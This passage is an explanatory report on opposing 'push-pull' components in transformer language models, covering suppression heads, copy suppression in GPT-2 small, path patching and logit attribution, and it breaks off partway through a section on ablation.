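# Push-Pull Circuits in Language-Model Transformers

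## What a push-pull circuit is

A push-pull circuit is a pattern inside a language model in which one part of the network raises some quantity and another part lowers it. Often the quantity is the score of a possible next word. For example, one component makes "Paris" more likely, another makes it less likely, and the output reflects the balance. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute, have found such opposed pairs in many transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current chatbots. They mostly published them under other names, such as negative heads, copy suppression, suppression neurons and layer correction. "Push-pull circuit" is a convenient label for the family rather than an established term.

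A network that adds 3 and then subtracts 1.8 could have just added 1.2. Whether using two opposing halves is wasteful depends on how they connect.

### From text to a prediction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and the model predicts the next token from the result. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel and move information from one token position to another. The MLP works on each position separately. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which computes one number from the vector at that position and adds to that vector a fixed output vector scaled by the number.

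The important word is "adds". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the description that most later work relies on: every head and every MLP layer adds its output to a running vector at each position, the residual stream. At the last layer that vector is simply a sum,

$x = e + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_n$

where $e$ is the vector the token started with and each $o$ is the output of one component. (A component, here, is anything that writes to the stream: a head, a neuron, a whole layer.) Textbooks usually present attention differently, with the results of all heads stacked together and multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same thing, algebraically, as giving every head its own output matrix and summing. Without that result it would make little sense to speak of one head pushing against another,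 because neither would have a contribution of its own.

Researchers say that a component "reads from" the stream and "writes to" it, which is shorthand for matrix multiplications. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a recent survey, still describes heads this way. A head uses two pairs of matrices. One pair sets how much weight the head gives to each earlier token, and the other sets what vector the head adds as a result. Push and pull differ in that vector. A head that puts all its attention on an earlier "Paris" can add a vector that favours "Paris" as the next word or one that counts against it, and the attention pattern looks the same in both cases.

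Because the residual stream is a sum, whatever a component writes stays there until another component subtracts it. A transformer has no separate operation for deleting a particular signal, so a component must add the signal's negative to reduce it. This makes suppression an output that can be measured like any other.

The components raise and lower features. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, calls a feature a property of the input, admits that the idea is fuzzy, and explains it mainly by example. One such feature is that a token is the last one in the phrase "Eiffel Tower", which a later layer can use to look up another feature, "is in Paris". In practice researchers treat a feature as a direction in the space of vectors, and the further the stream extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Because the direction need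 not line up with any single neuron, many researchers use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a vector into a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. But single neurons may be better units than is often assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as these autoencoders do. Research on opposing pairs uses both neurons and autoencoder features.

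The word "circuit" is also used loosely. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) defines a circuit as the path through a model's heads and MLPs that computes some behaviour, and acknowledges that older definitions were stricter. The looser definition is enough for this report.

### Measuring a push and a pull

After the last layer the model compares the final vector with one stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, the token's unembedding vector $u_t$. The comparison is a dot product, which is large and positive when two vectors point the same way and negative when they point in opposite ways. Just before it comes a normalisation step, which (leaving out some details) divides the stream by a measure of its own size, $s$. The result is the token's score, or logit:

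$z_t = \dfrac{u_t \cdot x}{s} = \dfrac{u_t \cdot e}{s} + \dfrac{u_t \cdot o_1}{s} + \dots + \dfrac{u_t \cdot o_n}{s}$

The logit splits into one term per component because $x$ is a sum. The term $u_t \cdot o_c / s$ is the direct logit attribution of component $c$ for token $t$. The component is a promoter of that token if the term is positive and a suppressor if it is negative. For a feature that is not a word, the feature's own direction replaces $u_t$.

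The value of $s$ depends on the whole stream, so changing any one component slightly rescales the terms of all the others. Analysts take $s$ from the undisturbed run and treat it as a constant. The terms then add up exactly to the logit the model produced, but they do not give the exact effect of removing a component.

The same dot product can be used on components of every size. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* applies it to single attention heads. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) applies it to each MLP neuron's contribution. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) interprets the sign the same way for attention and MLP outputs, treating a positive logit as promotion and a negative one as suppression.

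To get from logits to probabilities the model applies softmax, which raises the number $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$p_t = \dfrac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$

Only differences between logits matter in this formula. A component that added 2 to every token's logit would appear to promote every token but would not change their probabilities. A common remedy is to subtract the component's average effect over the vocabulary, so that "raises a token" means "raises its logit more than the average token's".

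If two tokens, A and B, start with equal logits and we ignore the rest of the vocabulary, each has a probability of 50%. Suppose a promoter adds 3.0 to A's logit and a suppressor subtracts 1.8. The net gain is 1.2, which softmax turns into a probability of 77% for A. Without the suppressor, the gain would be 3.0 and the probability 95%. The suppressor therefore cuts the odds of A over B from about 20 to 1 to a little over 3 to 1. A is the top prediction in both cases, so someone who looked only at the top prediction would not notice the suppressor. This is probably one reason such pairs are easy to miss.

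Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the output, not the effect it has by changing the input of later layers. To include both, researchers use ablation, in which they remove a component's output or replace it with an average, then run the model again to see what changes. Using an average is often better, because later layers were trained with the component's usual output and may never otherwise receive zero. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used ablation on prompts that contain a repeated name and whose correct continuation is a different name. The study replaced one head's output at a time with its average over prompts and positions built on the same sentence template, then measured how much the model's preference for the correct name shrank. In each of three models, with 160 million, 410 million and one billion parameters, it selected the head whose replacement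 reduced that preference most. All three heads attended strongly to the second occurrence of the repeated name, though by differing amounts (average attention of 0.934, 0.336 and 0.527).

Interventions can also reveal an unexpected pull. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) compared conversations in which a model had first answered yes or no to measure how much the first answer carries over into the next, which it calls the coupling. Copying the outputs of the ten highest-ranked heads from the yes conversation into the no conversation reproduced 1.24 times the coupling in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and between 1.06 and 1.44 times in several other small models. Copying ten random heads reproduced between −0.01 and 0.10 times the coupling. Ten heads can produce more than the whole effect only if something else reduces it. Knocking out the same ten heads left a negative coupling, between −0.36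 and −0.15, so the other heads were pushing in the opposite direction. This resembles the 3.0 and 1.8 example, but it is a total over many heads, and some of the remaining heads may have behaved differently once the ten were gone. The overshoot is also absent in the large models, with 70 to 72 billion parameters, where the top ten heads carry only 0.28 to 0.40 of the coupling.

### One target or two answers

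"Push-pull" can mean two different things in a language model, and papers on suppression do not always separate them.

In the sense used here, called the same-target sense, both components write to one target with opposite signs. The suppressor works against the promoter, so removing it moves the prediction further in the promoter's direction, from 77% to 95% in the example.

In what might be called the two-answer sense, one component raises the right answer and another lowers its rival, so both help the right answer. Suppose a promoter adds 1.5 to A while a suppressor takes 1.5 from B. A's lead is again 3.0 and its probability 95%, but removing the suppressor now lowers that probability to 82%. The suppressing heads in *Copying Before Suppression* are of this kind, and the study found them because the correct name did worse without them.

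Many studies measure the difference between two logits instead of a single logit, which makes this confusion more likely. When the measure is A's logit minus B's, a head that raises A's logit by 2 and a head that lowers B's by 2 both score +2. Telling whether a head pushes or pulls requires looking at each logit separately.

Negation offers good examples of the two-answer sense. A "not" in the prompt should make the model avoid the answer it would otherwise give. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tested whether models do this by promoting the new answer or suppressing the old one, and found that they do both, but that promotion has the larger effect. When the original answer was "Europe", attention in the middle layers only weakly suppressed tokens such as "Europeans" and "europe".

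*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examined individual heads in Gemma 3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. For a head in layer 31, the study restored the contribution from the answer tokens that the head makes when the prompt has no negation, and changed nothing else. The log-probability of the original answer rose by 0.129 nats, making that answer about 14% more likely, so the head had been modestly suppressing it under negation. The log-probability of the alternative answer fell by 0.028 nats. In one worked case, the original answer was "Red" and the model's new answer was "Blue". The head's change under negation lowered variants of "Red" and raised words related to black, but did not raise "Blue". Evidently, different heads can lower the old answer and raise the new one.

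Which of the two senses applies depends on the choice of target. In the repeated-name example, the suppressing head is a helper with respect to the correct name. But *Copying Before Suppression* also found that, earlier in training, the model was already writing the repeated name into its prediction, and that this did harm. If some components of the finished model still do this, they are promoters with respect to the *repeated* name, the same head is their suppressor, and the two form a same-target pair. The claim that a head is half of a push-pull circuit is therefore incomplete without a specified target feature.

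Neither sense includes competition between tokens through softmax alone. Softmax makes the probabilities add up to one, so when one token's logit rises, every other token becomes less likely, even if no component lowered its logit. In the running example, the promoter acting alone reduces B's probability from 50% to 5% without changing B's logit. This effect could explain some or all of the alternative answer's small drop in the Gemma experiment, since the original answer was gaining at the same time.

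The clearest example of competition without suppression comes from a protein model. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, studied ESM2-8M, a small transformer trained on protein sequences, which almost always predicts the amino acid methionine at the start of a protein. They hid the first position and followed it with longer and longer chains of another amino acid, alanine. Methionine's logit stayed roughly constant while alanine's climbed, and after nine or ten repeats alanine overtook it. When they isolated the methionine circuit from the rest of the network, it predicted methionine at 41% of internal positions, against 0% in the full model. They attribute this difference to rival circuits that write stronger predictions of their own. The 41% result alone would also fit a suppressor, but the flat methionine logit in the chain experiment supports their explanation.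 In language models too, a fall in a token's probability is not enough to identify a suppressor, so the logits need to be checked first.

### Three ways to connect the two halves

A positive and a negative attribution for the same token do not show how the two components are connected. The components could be wired in at least three ways, each of which behaves differently under intervention.

A *reactive suppressor* reads the promoter's output and writes against it, so it takes away more when the promoter adds more, and nothing when the promoter adds nothing. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known case, in which later attention heads lower the logit of a token that earlier layers predict, provided the token already occurs in the text. This condition partly explains why a model would push and then pull instead of just pushing less, because the pull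 comes only in contexts where the push tends to be wrong.

A *shared-input suppressor* responds to the same earlier signal as the promoter, and each component writes its contribution independently of the other. Pure examples are hard to find in the literature. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* describes a fairly close case, in which a model answers questions that have several right answers, such as the cities of a country. The MLP layers promote all the possible answers and suppress the ones the model has already given. But only the suppression has to depend on which answers are already in the text, so the two share at most part of their input.

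An *eraser* removes a signal after other layers have used it. The residual stream has a limited number of dimensions, and many components write to it. Elhage and colleagues note that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. They found signs that some components clear space by reading a signal and writing back its negative. Some MLP neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, and some heads attend mainly to the current token and add a negated copy of what they read. The researchers called this "memory management" but cautioned that the evidence was only suggestive and that such components might delete information only under certain conditions.

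Firmer evidence came later from *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), which examined OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters. It found neurons that respond to particular tokens (such as "weather" and its variants, or "school" and "schools") and then suppress those tokens in the stream. This makes sense because the stream at each position begins as a description of the current word and has to end as a prediction of the next one, so the current word eventually gets in the way. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* followed the process in a four-layer model called gelu-4l, where later components consistently removed what an earlier head had written. The more that head appeared to add to a token's logit, the more the later components subtracted. Direct logit attribution was therefore misleading, because it assigned the early head a large effect on a word when hardly any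 of that effect served to change the output or survived to reach it.

An eraser has the same connections as a reactive suppressor, because both read a signal and write its opposite. They differ in whether the layers in between use the signal before it is removed. If those layers read the signal and act on it, the model loses nothing when the signal is deleted, and the pair works more like a scratchpad than like two components competing over the next word. Researchers can't tell which case they have by examining only the two components.

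The example from before shows how the wirings come apart under ablation. Let the promoter add 3.0 in every case. Let the reactive suppressor take away 60% of whatever the promoter wrote, let the shared-input suppressor take away a flat 1.8, and let the eraser remove the whole signal. The probability of A is then:

| Wiring | Model intact | Suppressor removed | Promoter removed |
|---|---|---|---|
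| Reactive suppressor | 77% | 95% | 50% |
| Shared-input suppressor | 77% | 95% | 14% |
| Eraser | 50% | 95% | 50% |

The first two rows differ only in the last column, which shows the effect of removing the promoter. In both rows, direct logit attribution gives 3.0 for the promoter and −1.8 for the suppressor, and removing the suppressor has the same effect. With a reactive suppressor, removing the promoter removes the pull as well as the push, so the two tokens end up level. With a shared-input suppressor, the pull continues unopposed, and A drops to 14%. The reactive case also shows why attribution and ablation can disagree about the same component. Attribution gives the promoter 3.0, but removing it reduces A's logit lead by only 1.2. Real components will rarely fit either case exactly. A head might respond partly to the promoter and partly to the surrounding text, and removing the promoter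 would then leave A somewhere between 14% and 50%.

The order of the layers alone rules out some wirings. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they can't read each other's output at that layer. If two of them oppose each other, they must be responding to the same earlier signal or to separate signals that happen to coincide. A reactive suppressor has to come after its promoter. In the standard layout, it can be an MLP in the same layer as a promoting head, because the MLP runs after the attention heads.

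### Where the name comes from

Neuroscientists used the term "push-pull" before transformers existed. Vision researchers use it for cells in the visual cortex in which excitation and inhibition are opposed, so that at a given spot in the cell's field of view, light excites the cell and darkness inhibits it, or the reverse. Researchers who model working memory use it for a circuit of two groups of neurons with opposite preferences.

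The working-memory version had reached artificial networks by 2019. In *Neural Networks with Motivation*, Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2019) studied how expected reward guides behaviour. They recorded 149 neurons in the ventral pallidum, a brain region involved in motivation, while three mice learned which sounds announced a drop of water and which an unpleasant puff of air. They found two large groups of neurons, one active for good outcomes and one for bad. They then trained a small recurrent network, one that feeds its own activity back into itself at each time step, on a similar task. Its 40 internal units also formed two such groups. Units within a group mostly excited each other, and units in opposite groups mostly inhibited each other. Shuvaev and colleagues took the name "push-pull circuit" from earlier memory models and attributed the same function to the structure, holding a value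 during the delay between the cue and the reward.

Only the pair of opposite signs carries over from the recurrent network to a transformer. In the recurrent network, the groups inhibit each other, so each strengthens itself by suppressing the other, and this loop maintains the memory. When a transformer computes the prediction at one position, the signal passes through the layers once, from bottom to top, so a later component can respond to an earlier one but cannot affect it in return.

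The term "push-pull" seems to be rare in work on language models. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, report an "emergent push-pull architecture" among the neurons behind a chatbot's refusals, but they mean it in the two-answer sense, with one group raising refusal and the other lowering compliance. Other papers that use the term are hard to find, but this is weak evidence that there are none, since an author can use it in the body of a paper without putting it in the title or abstract.

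## How opposing attention heads were first found

Much of the research on opposing attention heads goes back to Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, to explain how it gets the right answer on one ordinary task, from the input words to the prediction. They also found two heads that consistently push the model away from the right answer.

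### The task and the measure

The task, indirect object identification, is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, in this case "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, picking the names at random from a list of 100. A short rule solves all of them: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

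Their main measure was the logit difference between the two names,

$\Delta = z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}$

Under softmax, "Mary" is $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely as "John". Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, at which "Mary" is about 35 times as likely as "John". The right name was more likely than the other name in 99.3% of sentences, but its average probability was only 49% because the model also gave some probability to other words. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on what counts as correct. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a benchmark, reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, probably because it requires the right name to be more likely than every other word.

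Probability would be a poor measure of what one head contributes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference avoids this problem, but, as described earlier, it doesn't distinguish a head that lowers the logit for "Mary" from one that raises the logit for "John". Wang and colleagues needed further tests to tell them apart.

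### Path patching

The researchers introduced path patching to find the heads that matter. This method measures how one component affects another along a chosen route, while blocking the other routes the effect could take.

The method needs two prompts. The original is a normal sentence from the task. The new prompt uses the same template with three unrelated names, for example "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so nothing in this sentence indicates which name should come next. To measure the direct effect of one head on the output, the researcher runs the model four times:

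1. Run the original prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run the new prompt and store the outputs again.
3. Run the original prompt with the chosen head's output replaced by its output from the new prompt. Freeze all other heads at their stored original values, let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute, and record what arrives at the receiver, which here is the residual stream after the last layer.
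4. Run the original prompt once more with the receiver set to the recorded value, and read off the new logit difference.

If the chosen head normally copies "Mary" into the prediction, replacing its output with the one from the new prompt makes it copy "Alice" instead, which lowers the logit of "Mary" and so lowers $\Delta$. If the head normally lowers the logit of "Mary", the replacement removes that effect and $\Delta$ rises. Wang and colleagues averaged the change in $\Delta$ over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

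This method freezes the other heads, whereas ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output and lets everything downstream react. Without freezing, a head in layer 8 could seem to write a name when it only changed the behaviour of a head in layer 9. The effect is "direct" in a slightly looser sense than in direct logit attribution, because the signal may still pass through later MLPs.

The receiver can be either the model's output or the input of a later head, so a researcher can start from the prediction, find the heads that write to it, then find the heads that influence those, and so on back towards the model's input.

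Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, later checked how much of the result depends on the method. With ordinary activation patching, they detected only one of the three heads that Wang and colleagues had found copying the right name. They concluded that path patching and extensive manual inspection were both necessary. The results also depended on the measure. When they built the second prompt by swapping one name for the other, they detected both of the heads that work against the right answer using the logit difference, but only one using the probability of the right name.

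### Name movers and negative name movers

Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large direct effect on the output. Heads are conventionally numbered by layer and then by head within the layer, both counted from zero. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, while replacing heads 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it.

Wang and colleagues called the first three heads "name mover heads". At the last position of the prompt, these heads attend mostly to "Mary", with an average attention of 0.59. The more they attend to a name, the more their output raises its logit (a correlation above 0.81). To test whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, passed it through the matrices that determine what the head writes, and checked whether the same name was among the five tokens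 with the highest logits. The name was among them in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names as the name movers do, but they lower the logits of the names they attend to. The researchers flipped the sign of each head's output before running the copying test, and the name then reached the top five in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head. They called these heads negative name mover heads. The result rules out the other explanation for the heads' effect on the logit difference, which is that they raise "John". With "Mary" as the target, the name movers are promoters and the negative name movers are suppressors, which makes them a same-target pair.

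For the size of the effect, the most useful figures come from removing heads. Wang and colleagues assembled a circuit of 26 heads, replaced the outputs of all others with their averages on sentences with three unrelated names, and then removed heads from the circuit in the same way:

| Heads removed from the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| 11.10 | 3.13 |
| 10.7 | 3.27 |
| Both negative name movers | 4.07 |
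| All three name movers | 2.11 |

Removing both suppressors makes the circuit better at the task, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives two different figures for the intact circuit's logit difference. The table of removals lists 2.62, while the main text gives 87% of the full model's 3.56, which is 3.10. The two heads together therefore lower the logit difference by about 1.0 to 1.45. Without them, the odds of "Mary" over "John" would be roughly 2.6 to 4.3 times as high.

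Other heads partly compensate when all three name movers are removed, so the small drop doesn't show that the name movers do little. For related reasons, a head's rank can depend on how its effect is defined. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) compares two definitions of a head's indirect effect on this task, and head 9.9 ranks first under one and twelfth under the other.

The study also shows how easily suppressors can go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that left out the negative name movers and the heads that stand in for missing name movers. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.10 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was within 0.46. Someone who judged circuits only by this measure would have had no reason to include the suppressors. Presumably some of the pushes and pulls missing from the simpler circuit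 cancel each other out.

Wang and colleagues speculated that training produces heads that make the answer worse because they help the model "hedge". Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily, and being slightly less confident can reduce the overall penalty. They did not test this idea, but they did find that the behaviour extends beyond names. On sequences of random tokens repeated once, where copying gives the right continuation, the negative heads again made the correct token less likely.

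There are also signs that these heads are reactive suppressors, whose pull depends on the push. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, the negative heads pulled less, and 10.7 even began to favour the right name. McDougall and colleagues later identified head 10.7 as a case of the copy suppression described earlier. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) tested whether the effects of different groups of heads in this circuit simply add up. Of the three pairs of groups tested, the interaction between the name movers and negative name movers most improved predictions of new interventions. The interaction doesn't show which group responds to the other, but the order of the layers narrows the possibilities, because head 10.7 can read the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 but not that of 10.0, which is in the same layer.

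### S-inhibition heads redirect attention

The name movers copy whatever they attend to, so something must make them attend to "Mary" rather than "John". A head sets its attention by comparing a query vector, computed at the current position, with a key vector at each position up to that point (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Wang and colleagues ran path patching again with the name movers' query vectors as the receiver, and heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. When the researchers replaced the signals from all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called these four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for "subject".

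The name "S-inhibition heads" is misleading for anyone looking for push-pull circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a GPT-5 answer about this circuit in which these heads "actively suppress" the subject's logit. According to Wang and colleagues, the heads inhibit attention. They write a signal at the last position that changes the name movers' queries, so the name movers copy less of "John". The logit of "John" ends up lower than it would have been only because the name movers add less to it.

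An experiment on the contents of the signal makes this clearer. The researchers replaced the outputs of the four heads with their outputs on altered sentences, so that the signal carried the wrong name, the wrong position, or both. The resulting logit difference roughly followed

$\Delta \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$

where $P$ is 1 if the signal points to the right position for the repeated name and −1 if it points to the other name's position. $T$ is 1 if the signal carries the repeated name, 0 if it carries an unrelated one and −1 if it carries the other name. Position therefore matters more than identity. With both reversed, $\Delta$ fell from 3.55 to −3.16, and the name movers attended to "John" and copied it. The same heads that normally copy "Mary" were now producing the wrong answer.

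The circuit needs the S-inhibition heads to produce the right answer, whereas the negative name movers work against that answer. Removing all four S-inhibition heads leaves the circuit with a logit difference of 0.24, so it barely distinguishes the two names. The position information comes from earlier heads, which detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before.

### The same heads on another task

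These results came from one small model and one type of sentence. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick repeated the analysis on the larger GPT-2 medium and then compared the results with those from a second task.

On indirect objects they found largely the same circuit as in GPT-2 small, but its one negative head, 19.1, supports the right answer, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small work against it. Head 19.1 attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John", which is push-pull in the two-answer sense described earlier. It is also the most important head of all, as measured by path patching.

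In the second task, Colored Objects, the prompt gives one solved example, then describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time. Of the 32 heads that were most important for the two tasks, 25 were important for both, including the main heads that copy the answer. Three were important only for Colored Objects, where they pass on which object the question is about. The other four, the negative head and three inhibition heads, were important only for the indirect-object task.

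The negative and inhibition heads were still active on Colored Objects, but had little useful effect. The inhibition heads spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example, without singling out the wrong ones. Replacing their outputs improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%, so they were slightly harmful. Head 19.1 wrote against the colours it attended to, but it usually gave them less than 5% of its attention. Most of the rest went to the first token, which researchers often take as a sign that a head is idle. Head 19.1 accounted for about 1% of the logit difference.

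Merullo and his co-authors then forced these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, half each, and left the rest of the model alone. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head only | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new mistakes, and the later copying heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit. However, the researchers had to know the right answer to specify which colours the heads should avoid. The experiment therefore shows that the model has a working mechanism for ruling out alternatives but lacks a good signal on this task for which ones to rule out. Finding a suppressor on one task is thus weak evidence that it matters on another.

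### Does the task need a suppressor?

Because a language model learns from all kinds of text, its circuit for one task may contain parts that exist for other reasons. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, instead trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of indirect object identification. Each sequence lists two names, repeats one of them, and ends with a marker, after which the model must produce the other name. The models had no MLPs or normalisation, and their vocabulary was six names and two markers.

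With one layer and one head, a model gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. With two heads in that layer, and the same number of parameters, it solved every sequence. Adhikari found that one head writes roughly the sum of the directions for the two names, and the other writes roughly their difference. If $c$ stands for the correct name and $w$ for the wrong one, the total is

$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c$

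In what Adhikari calls an additive-contrastive circuit, both heads raise the correct name, which doubles the effect. The additive head also raises the wrong name, but the contrastive head lowers it, so their effects on that name cancel. The heads are therefore a same-target pair, with the wrong name as the target. Their roles are not perfectly separate, since the contrastive head also writes somewhat in the direction of the sum.

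So the task can be solved without anything like the negative name movers of GPT-2 small, which make the correct name less likely. This agrees with the removal results, where the circuit did better without them. If these heads are useful, it must be on other text, where the model is often about to copy the wrong word. Adhikari similarly argues that circuits in broadly trained models may be more complicated than any single task requires. But the tiny model can't show that a general language model would be better off without such heads. Its training data always determined the answer, so hedging never improved its predictions. There were also only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them, so perfect accuracy is little evidence of how the solution would handle new sentences.

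It is less clear whether the task requires a component that lowers the wrong name's score. The two-head model has one, but this shows only that such a solution works. GPT-2 small achieves most of its performance by redirecting attention, which keeps the wrong name from being copied. Adhikari also trained a model with one head in each of two layers, in which the second head relied on the first. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries cut accuracy by about 100%, and removing it from the values, which carry the content that the head copies, cut it by about 93%. This is closer to how GPT-2 small works, where earlier heads affect both where a later head attends and what it copies.

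*Copying Before Suppression* found harmful copying of the repeated name early in training. When the researchers changed the name at the position that certain heads read from, those heads' contribution shifted to the new name, as expected of heads that simply copy. The heads that suppress the repeated name became important later in training. This suggests that suppression corrects copying the model had already learned, perhaps because copying is useful in so much other text.

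## How one attention head suppresses words that earlier layers predict

McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7, one of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, on ordinary text from OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They concluded that the head's main role is to lower a word's logit when earlier layers predict that word and it already occurs in the text. They call this copy suppression. On this account, the head is not specific to names. It lowers the correct name's logit in the indirect-object task because earlier heads have copied that name into the prediction.

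### The three steps

A model that reads "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war". In GPT-2 small, three things happen at the position of "and", where the model predicts the next word:

1. Earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the sentence.
2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

Once head 10.7 lowers "love", "war" can become the top prediction. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, the researchers' blog post about the paper, reports that without the head's output, the model completes the phrase as "love and love". The head therefore decides the top prediction here. In this pair, "love" is the target, the earlier layers are the promoter, and head 10.7 is the suppressor.

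McDougall and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what the earlier layers predict. This method converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into logits as if that layer were the last. The result is approximate because later layers normally keep changing the stream.

They then checked how common the three steps are. They replaced the head's output with its average and found the predictions where this increased the loss (the training penalty described earlier) most. The top 5% of predictions accounted for half of the head's total benefit. They sampled cases from this 5% and counted a case as copy suppression if the same word from the text was among the ten most likely next words before the head acted, the two words the head attended to most, and the ten words whose logits the head lowered most. In the sample, 80% of cases qualified. One was the sentence "Millions of Adobe users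 picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", where the head makes a third "Adobe" less likely and "passwords" more likely.

This sample contains only cases where the head was especially helpful, so it can't show what the head does in other cases. McDougall and colleagues examined the head's weights to find out.

### Where the head attends and what it writes

The two pairs of matrices in an attention head have names: the query-key (QK) part sets where the head attends, and the output-value (OV) part sets what it writes. If $x_D$ is the residual stream at the current position and $x_S$ the stream at an earlier one, the attention score between them is, leaving out some details,

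$\text{score}_{DS} = x_D^\top W_{QK}\, x_S$

Softmax turns the scores for all available positions into weights $a_{DS}$ that add up to one, and the head writes

$o_D = \sum_S a_{DS}\, W_{OV}\, x_S$

The matrices $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are fixed once training ends, so a researcher can work out what a head would do with any pair of words without running the model on any text.

Real residual streams contain a lot of information at once, so the researchers used simplified inputs. For a token $s$ that occurs in the text, they used $m_s$, the output of the first MLP layer when it receives that token alone. This vector represents the token better than the vector the model starts with. When they deleted the starting vector from the stream just after the first MLP layer, the model's average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. For a token $t$ that the model is about to predict,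 they used its unembedding vector $u_t$.

The output-value part gives one number for every pair of tokens,

$O_{ts} = u_t^\top W_{OV}\, m_s$

which is how much the head adds to the logit of token $t$ when it attends fully to token $s$, apart from the normalisation step. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, then attending to "love" should lower "love" more than almost any other word. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten that the head would lower most. There are about 50,000 tokens, so this would happen by chance in about 0.02% of cases. For 98.86%, the token was in the bottom 5%. Results on real text were similar. In cases where the head gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

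The exceptions were largely function words such as "of", "that" and "the". The head also often suppresses variants of a word more than the word itself. In 42% of the cases from real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In nine out of ten of these cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the attended one, such as a singular, a capitalised form or another word with the same root. After "prisons", for example, the head suppresses "prison". McDougall and colleagues suggest "semantic copy suppression" as a better description.

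The query-key part gives a second table of numbers,

$Q_{ps} = u_p^\top W_{QK}\, m_s$

which is how strongly a position that predicts $p$ attends to an earlier position that holds $s$. For 95.72% of tokens, the highest score was for the token itself. So a position that is about to predict "love" would usually attend more strongly to "love" than to any other word in the vocabulary, if "love" is there to attend to.

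Head 10.7 appears to match a predicted word with an earlier word, as the second step requires. This number could also have a simpler explanation. GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both the starting vectors and the unembedding vectors, so $u_p$ could also represent the word at the current position, and the head might just match that word with earlier copies of itself. To test this, the researchers replaced $u_p$ with $m_p$, which better represents a word that is present in the text. The match became much weaker, which is evidence against the simpler explanation.

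### What the 76.9% figure measures

The tables show what the head would do with simplified inputs. To find out how much of its behaviour on real text they explain, McDougall and colleagues devised an ablation that removes everything except copy suppression. It has two parts:

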